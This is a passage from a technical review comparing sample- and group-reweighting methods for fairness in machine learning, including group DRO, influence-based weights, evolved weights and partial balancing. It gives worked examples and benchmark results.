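Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more useful because men's kidneys varied more in size. In TotalSegmentator, for example, the standard deviation of left kidney volume was 80 mL for men and 69 mL for women. But their results for age don't fit this explanation. Models outlined the left kidneys of people under 50 better after training only on people over 70, although the older group's left kidneys varied less in size. Training on men also didn't help with every organ, since the score for women's livers in AMOS fell from 0.97 to 0.94.

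### When one group's task is harder

Some groups do need more than an equal share. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) simulated data for men and women in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* and made the women's task harder by flipping some of their training labels. Equal shares gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap when no labels were flipped. As they flipped more of the women's labels, the best share of women rose. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, random label errors raise a group's σ, because a model needs more samples to average them out.

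In tests on real images, Claucich and colleagues considered the task harder for whichever sex had lower accuracy after training on equal shares of men and women. For lung problems in CheXpert, women had slightly lower accuracy, and the best training mix was 60% women. For blond hair in CelebA, men had lower accuracy, and the best mix was 80% men, which narrowed the gap between the sexes by 3.4 points compared with equal shares and slightly raised overall accuracy.

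These results don't necessarily contradict Alloula and colleagues' finding that poor initial accuracy is an unreliable guide, because low accuracy can come from a high σ or a high δ, and more data would reduce only σ. Claucich and colleagues' definition of difficulty doesn't separate the two, so their results for two datasets don't show that every group with low accuracy would benefit in the same way.

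Their main proposal needs neither weights nor group labels. They trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points and other chance variation, and combined their predictions. On CelebA with 80% men, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women.

### A shortcut that balancing leaves in place

Balancing can also fail because the features still give the model a misleading shortcut. Schrouff and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when it is enough to make group and label independent in the training data to remove such shortcuts. They divide the information in the features into a part connected only with the label, a part connected only with the group, and an entangled part connected with both.

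Balancing provably succeeds if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same label, the part of the input connected only with the label does not depend on the group. Second, in the balanced data, the rest of the input does not help predict the label once that part is known. The best model for the balanced data then has the same error however strongly group and label are associated in the population, and no model does better.

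These conditions tend to hold when the label causes the features and no other factor interferes, as when a disease changes how an X-ray looks. They tend to fail when the features cause the label, as when a review's text determines whether readers find it helpful.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this with images of digits that had a band of colored noise at the top. The model had to predict whether the digit was small (label 0) or large (label 1). The noise was red for group 0 and blue for group 1, and most of the red images had the same label. The team then tested the models on images where group and label were unrelated. Accuracy for the worst combination of group and label was 38% without balancing and 84% with it.

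In a second version, the noise in the training images was red only if both the group and the label were 0. After balancing, average accuracy was 67%, but accuracy for the worst combination of group and label was 0%.

The likely reason is that every red training image had label 0, so the model learned to predict label 0 whenever it detected red. If color depends only on the group in the test images, then test images from group 0 with label 1 are also red, and the model gets all of them wrong. Weights can't correct this rule, because the training data contain no red images with label 1. Equal group weight would fail for the same reason.

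### Equal numbers, unequal gradients

Drawing equal numbers from each group doesn't guarantee that the groups affect training equally. To measure the imbalance, *Fairness via Group Contribution Matching* compares the size of the two groups' gradients for each parameter, separately for positives and negatives, and averages the ratios. A ratio of 1 means the groups contribute equally.

In one experiment, a network trained on CelebA predicted whether people had labeled a face attractive. In ordinary training, the ratio between the sexes was 1.76 for negatives and 3.0 for positives. Drawing 32 images from each combination of sex and label at every step lowered both ratios only to about 1.5. It did reduce unfairness, since the sum of the gaps between the sexes in true and false positive rates fell from 48 points to 5.

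On the Adult data, the same approach made both measures worse. With 100 people from each combination at every step, the combined gap rose from 9.6 to 14.0 points, and the gradient ratio for positives moved further from 1.

The paper concludes that unequal contributions cause unfairness and proposes adding a penalty to the loss when the groups' gradients differ in size. But a sample's gradient depends partly on how wrong the prediction is. In logistic regression, for example, it equals the prediction error multiplied by the sample's features. A group with larger errors will tend to have larger gradients, and training uses those gradients to correct the errors. On CelebA, the gap between the groups' error rates almost disappeared while the ratio of their contributions was still 1.5, so groups can have similar error rates without contributing equally.

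## Weights set by group loss or by search instead of group size

Equal group weighting sets each group's weight using only the number of samples in the group. A small group gets the same boost whether the model performs well or badly on it, and whether or not more weight would help. Other methods set the weights according to each group's loss, or try many weights and keep those that work best on held-out data. Most comparisons between these methods use groups that combine a label with an attribute, so the size-based method they test is joint balancing.

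### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimize max_g L_g

A weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The goal is therefore the same as minimizing Σ_g q_g L_g for the worst possible choice of the shares q_g, which must sum to 1. Training alternates between adjusting the shares and adjusting the model. Holstege and colleagues describe a common rule for the shares, which multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the group's loss:

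q_g ← q_g × e^(η L_g)

The shares are then rescaled to sum to 1. The number η controls how fast they change.

Suppose both groups start with a share of 0.5, η is 1, and the loss is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority. The first update multiplies the minority's share by 2.23 and the majority's by 1.22, which gives 0.65 and 0.35 after rescaling. Training with these shares lowers the minority's loss to 0.6 and raises the majority's to 0.3. The second update raises the minority's share to 0.71. In the 900/100 example, that share gives each minority member a weight of 7.1, compared with 5 under equal group weight. η is usually much smaller than 1, so the shares change gradually.

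Hashimoto and colleagues brought this kind of objective into fairness research in *Fairness without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were concerned that users who are served badly leave a service, so their share of the next round of training data becomes even smaller. Their method needs no group labels and emphasizes samples with high losses, which limits the average loss of any group above a chosen size. Group DRO applies the same idea to groups the developer has listed.

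### Where the shares settle

The shares stop changing when the groups' losses are equal, and that point has no direct connection to group size. The earlier regression example, in which two groups differ only by a constant δ, makes this easy to calculate. Let p be the minority's share of the weight, and let s_A and s_B be the variance of the unpredictable noise in the majority's and the minority's outcomes. With plenty of data, the losses are p²δ² + s_A for the majority and (1 − p)²δ² + s_B for the minority. They are equal when:

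p = 1/2 + (s_B − s_A) / (2δ²)

Group DRO therefore ends up weighting the two groups equally only if their outcomes are equally noisy. The table uses δ = 1 and a noise variance of 1 for the majority.

| Minority's noise variance | Minority's share under group DRO | Loss of each group under group DRO | Majority and minority losses under equal group weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.25 and 0.85 |
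| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.49 | 1.25 and 1.65 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.25 and 2.25 |

In the first row, the minority is better off than the majority under equal group weight, so group DRO gives the minority less than half the weight. A developer who wants to help whichever group is worse off would prefer this weighting.

The last row shows the drawback. Noise in a group's data raises its weight even though no model can predict that noise. Raising the minority's share from 0.9 to 1 lowers its loss by 0.01 and raises the majority's by 0.19. Equal group weight would rule out this change, because it allows a rise in the majority's average loss only if the minority's falls by at least as much.

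A large neural network can fit every training sample. All the group losses are then close to zero, so the shares barely change, even if the network does badly on new members of one group. Holstege and colleagues note that group DRO is prone to this kind of overfitting.

### How simple balancing compares

In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022), Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing groups by size did about as well as more complex methods such as these. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), Qiao, Wu and colleagues list that study's results for balanced sampling next to those of other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on the four benchmarks described earlier, with average accuracy in parentheses where Qiao and colleagues report it.

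| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) | 55.6 (92.1) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 69.3 (91.1) | 72.6 (78.6) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 70.0 (89.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2) | 74.7 (82.1) |
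| Influence-based weights | 92.9 (94.9) | 87.0 (90.9) | 71.7 (85.9) | 78.5 (79.8) |

Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the samples the model got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy averages 77.4% across the four benchmarks, compared with 78.4% for balanced sampling and 82.0% for group DRO. More than half of group DRO's lead over balanced sampling comes from MultiNLI. On CivilComments, balanced sampling has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table. Many of these figures come from separate studies that tuned their models differently, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

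Holstege and colleagues compared size-based weights with group DRO under the same conditions, refitting only the last layer of each network. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 1.7 points higher on Waterbirds, 3.6 points higher on a two-class version of MultiNLI, and 0.3 points lower on CelebA. These results broadly support Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion.

Later work changed the advice on how to balance. LaBonte and colleagues found that balanced sampling and weighting can collapse during long fine-tuning, so refitting only the last layer on a balanced subset is often safer. In the table, this refitting beats balanced sampling on three of the four benchmarks, even though balanced sampling requires a group label for every training sample.

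### Adaptive weights for hard samples

Chai and Wang keep the total weight of every group equal but change how it is divided among the group's members. Within each group, their weights maximize:

Σ w_i l_i − α Σ w_i²

Here l_i is the loss of sample i, and the weights must be nonnegative and sum to the constant c. The first term alone would put all the weight on the sample with the highest loss. The second penalizes uneven weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is:

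w_i = max(0, (l_i − λ) / (2α))

λ is the number that makes the weights sum to c. The table shows the weights for a group of four samples with c = 4.

| α | Loss 2.0 | Loss 1.0 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

As α grows, the weights approach equal weight for each group. The losses of an ordinary model determine the first weights. Each later round retrains the model with the current weights and updates them from the new losses, until the weights settle.

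When Chai and Wang added label errors to three datasets, their method's accuracy and fairness held up better than those of the alternatives. Label errors are a plausible weakness of this method because mislabeled samples tend to have high losses.

### The "Reweighing" result on the Adult data

One of Chai and Wang's comparisons seems to show that weighting groups equally fails. They predicted which people in the Adult data had high incomes, with men and women as the groups. A baseline called "Reweighing" cut accuracy from 84.14% to 78.36% and raised one measure of disparity between the sexes from 18.40 to 23.22 percentage points.

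| | Ordinary training | "Reweighing" | Separate cutoffs | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.14 | 78.36 | 82.21 | 82.44 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 18.40 | 23.22 | 13.02 | 17.14 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 14.60 | 1.59 | 4.11 | 1.74 |
| Gap in true negative rates | 7.87 | 13.76 | 4.02 | 7.17 |

The measure that rose, disparate impact, is defined in this paper as the difference in positive prediction rates, not their ratio as in the postpartum studies. The same model almost closed the gap in true positive rates. These results are compatible because about 30% of the men in the Adult data have high incomes, compared with about 11% of the women. Even a model with identical error rates for both sexes would give men more positive predictions.

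The weights used in "Reweighing" are less clear. Chai and Wang say it assigns balancing weights to population groups, and their theory uses the same name for a weight of c / n_g, which is equal group weight. But their results look more like those of joint balancing. Men make up about two-thirds of the Adult data, so equal group weight would give each man a weight of about 0.75 and each woman about 1.5, and leave the share of high earners in each group unchanged. Such mild weights are unlikely to lower accuracy by almost 6 points or remove a 15-point gap in true positive rates.

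Joint balancing, by contrast, trains the model as if half of each sex had high incomes, which leads to many more positive predictions. It also lowered accuracy by 4 points in Yu and colleagues' test on the same data. Kamiran–Calders reweighing is an unlikely explanation for the Adult result because it usually narrows the gap in positive predictions. Chai and Wang explicitly define subgroups by both group and outcome in their regression experiments, and they describe this as similar to what they did for classification. The Adult result is therefore weak evidence against equal group weight.

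The adaptive weights reduced accuracy much less. Separate cutoffs for men and women, chosen after training by Hardt and colleagues' method, were almost as accurate and had smaller gaps on two of the three measures. Chai and Wang do not report accuracy for each sex, so the table can't show how the worse-off group fared.

### Searching for group weights

A developer can also search for the weights. Holstege and colleagues start with the usual size-based weights and hold out part of the data. They refit the network's last layer, calculate how a small change in each group's weight would affect the loss on the held-out data, and adjust the weights accordingly. After repeating this many times, they keep the group weights that gave the lowest held-out loss.

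The table compares the usual version of each method with one that uses searched weights. These averages count every group equally, unlike those in the earlier benchmark table. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Method | Average of the groups, usual → searched | Worst group, usual → searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Size-based weights | 90.9 → 92.0 | 82.6 → 85.4 |
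| CelebA | Size-based weights | 90.5 → 90.7 | 85.7 → 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | Size-based weights | 84.0 → 84.3 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91.5 → 92.6 | 84.3 → 88.5 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.1 → 90.7 | 85.3 → 89.7 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 84.5 → 84.4 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| CelebA | Group subsetting | 89.1 → 89.2 | 87.6 → 83.3 |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 88.5 → 88.2 | 79.2 → 75.6 |

The first three rows are the most relevant to whether equal weights are a good choice, because the search there aimed for the highest average with every group counted equally. It raised that average by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, so equal weights were close to the best for this purpose. That they were not quite the best agrees with the earlier formula for the best group share, which favors less than equal weight for a small group when data are limited. The worst group gained more, between 1.3 and 4.0 points,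 although the search was not aiming at worst-group accuracy.

For group DRO, the goal of the search was to lower the worst group's loss on the held-out data. Choosing a few group weights leaves less room for overfitting than training all the last layer's parameters for the worst group. This may explain the gains of more than 4 points on two of the datasets.

Results got worse in the last two rows. For group subsetting on CelebA, searching improved the average slightly, but the worst group lost 4.3 points. For Just Train Twice, the search found no better weights, even on the data used to choose them.

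Holstege and colleagues also repeated the CelebA test of size-based weights with less data. Searching for weights helped most with about a tenth of the original data. It helped less with a twentieth, probably because the data set aside for choosing weights had become too small to do so reliably.

### Weights for individual samples

Qiao and colleagues search for a weight for each sample. They first train a network normally on 90% of the training data, without group labels. They then refit its last layer on the other 10% and use a separate set with group labels to decide which of those samples should count for more.

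To make this decision, they estimate how much each group's loss would change if a sample's weight rose slightly. The estimate is called the sample's influence on the group:

influence of sample i on group g = −(∇L_g)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇l_i

∇L_g and ∇l_i are the gradients of the group's loss and the sample's loss with respect to the last layer's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the influence is negative, more weight on the sample should lower the group's loss. The method combines the influences across groups, emphasizing high-loss groups with the same kind of update as group DRO. It then adjusts the sample weights, refits the layer and repeats these steps 50 to 100 times.

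The weights of the best models did not add up to the same total in every group, although minority groups gained weight and most majority groups lost it. Members of the same group also had very different weights. Qiao and colleagues did not test the effect of forcing the totals to be equal, so the better results could come from the unequal totals, the differences within groups, or both.

The closest comparison is last-layer retraining on balanced groups, which uses the same number of group labels. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 82.5% with the influence-based method and 81.5% with last-layer retraining. The influence-based method had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and CivilComments, lower on CelebA and the same on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was lower on three of the four benchmarks, with the largest gap, 2.3 points, on MultiNLI.

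The advantage was clearer when Qiao and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the labels in the data used to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, nearly all the mislabeled minority samples received weights close to zero, whereas equal group weight would have given them the same large weight as the correctly labeled ones.

### Evolved weights

Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find weights. This method repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best solutions. Each solution assigned a weight between 0 and 2 to each combination of group and label. The algorithm evaluated about 1,000 solutions per run and searched for good trade-offs between one measure of performance and one of unfairness. Saini and colleagues then trained random forests on 11 datasets to compare the evolved weights with ordinary training and with Kamiran–Calders reweighing.

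The score was the hypervolume, the area covered by a method's set of trade-offs. It is larger when the models perform better, are fairer or cover a wider range of trade-offs. When the measures were accuracy and demographic parity, evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. When the fairness measure was based on false negative rates, the number dropped to two datasets with accuracy as the performance measure and five with AUC.

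The design of the comparison favors a search. The alternatives also had 1,000 models per run, but those models all used the same weights and differed only in their random seeds, so they were unlikely to cover a wide range of trade-offs. A larger hypervolume also doesn't mean that any single model beats the one a developer would have chosen without a search. The algorithm could have tried equal group weight, but the study did not test that setting separately or compare methods by worst-group accuracy.

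Searching for weights that improve fairness can also lead to levelling down. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people, in which new weights cut group B's rate of positive predictions from 75% to 25% while group A's stays at zero. The demographic parity gap narrows from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy remains 67%, but nobody in group A benefits.

### Full or partial balancing

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, compare joint balancing with a search that can add less or more data than joint balancing does. Joint balancing adds data until all four combinations of group and label are as large as the largest. The search starts from the original data and adds or removes extra data for one combination at a time. It uses cross-validation, which tests models on parts of the data left out of their training, and rejects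 changes that lower accuracy by more than a set limit. Among the remaining changes, it picks the one that most reduces the gap in true positive rates.

They ran both methods with weights and with synthetic samples. SMOTE, one way to make synthetic samples, creates new points between similar real ones. The table gives results averaged over 200 runs of a simulation with 3,000 positives and 6,000 negatives.

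| Training | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Full balancing, weights | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| Search, weights | 16.7 | 73.1 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| Search, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 |

The search removed about 7 more points of the gap than full balancing and lost less than half a point of accuracy. The test data contained equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label, which favors balancing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the original data may be more accurate on the original population.

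Another of their simulations isolates the effect of group size. Each group had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so joint balancing with weights was the same as equal group weight. As the smaller group shrank from 3,000 to 60 of the 6,000 people, the gap under ordinary training generally grew. Equal group weight generally narrowed it, but by less than balancing with synthetic samples did. The results became unstable as the smaller group neared 60 people, the size at which each member would have a weight of 50.

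On the COMPAS data, the search again left a smaller gap in true positive rate between men and women than full balancing did. The study reports only the gap, not the rate for each sex, so the women's rate may have risen or the men's may have fallen. In one simulation, the gap under ordinary training shrank at extreme imbalance because both groups' true positive rates had fallen.

### Labels and computing time

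All these methods use group labels somewhere, and the searches also need extra computation.

| Method | Group labels in the training data | Data for choosing settings | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group weight or joint balancing | All | None for the weights themselves | Almost none |
| Group DRO | All | Validation set with group labels | Little |
| Adaptive weights | All | Cross-validation | Repeated retraining |
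| Searched group weights | All | Validation set with group labels | Repeated refitting of the last layer |
| Influence-based weights | None | Two separate sets with group labels | 5 to 15 minutes after the initial training |
| Evolved weights | All | Cross-validation | About 10,000 model fits per run |
| Search for partial balancing | All | Cross-validation | A new set of fits for each candidate |

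The influence-based method is fast only because it refits one layer. Qiao and colleagues estimate that, without rougher approximations, one round for a whole image network on Waterbirds would take 18 hours.

The amount of data available for choosing weights can limit a search more than computing time does. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, the validation set had 1,199 images, of which only about 14 would have shown waterbirds on land. One more correct prediction among 14 images raises a group's accuracy by 7 percentage points, which is more than any gain from searching in their experiments. A developer with so few labeled examples of the smallest group has little basis for preferring weights found by search to equal ones.
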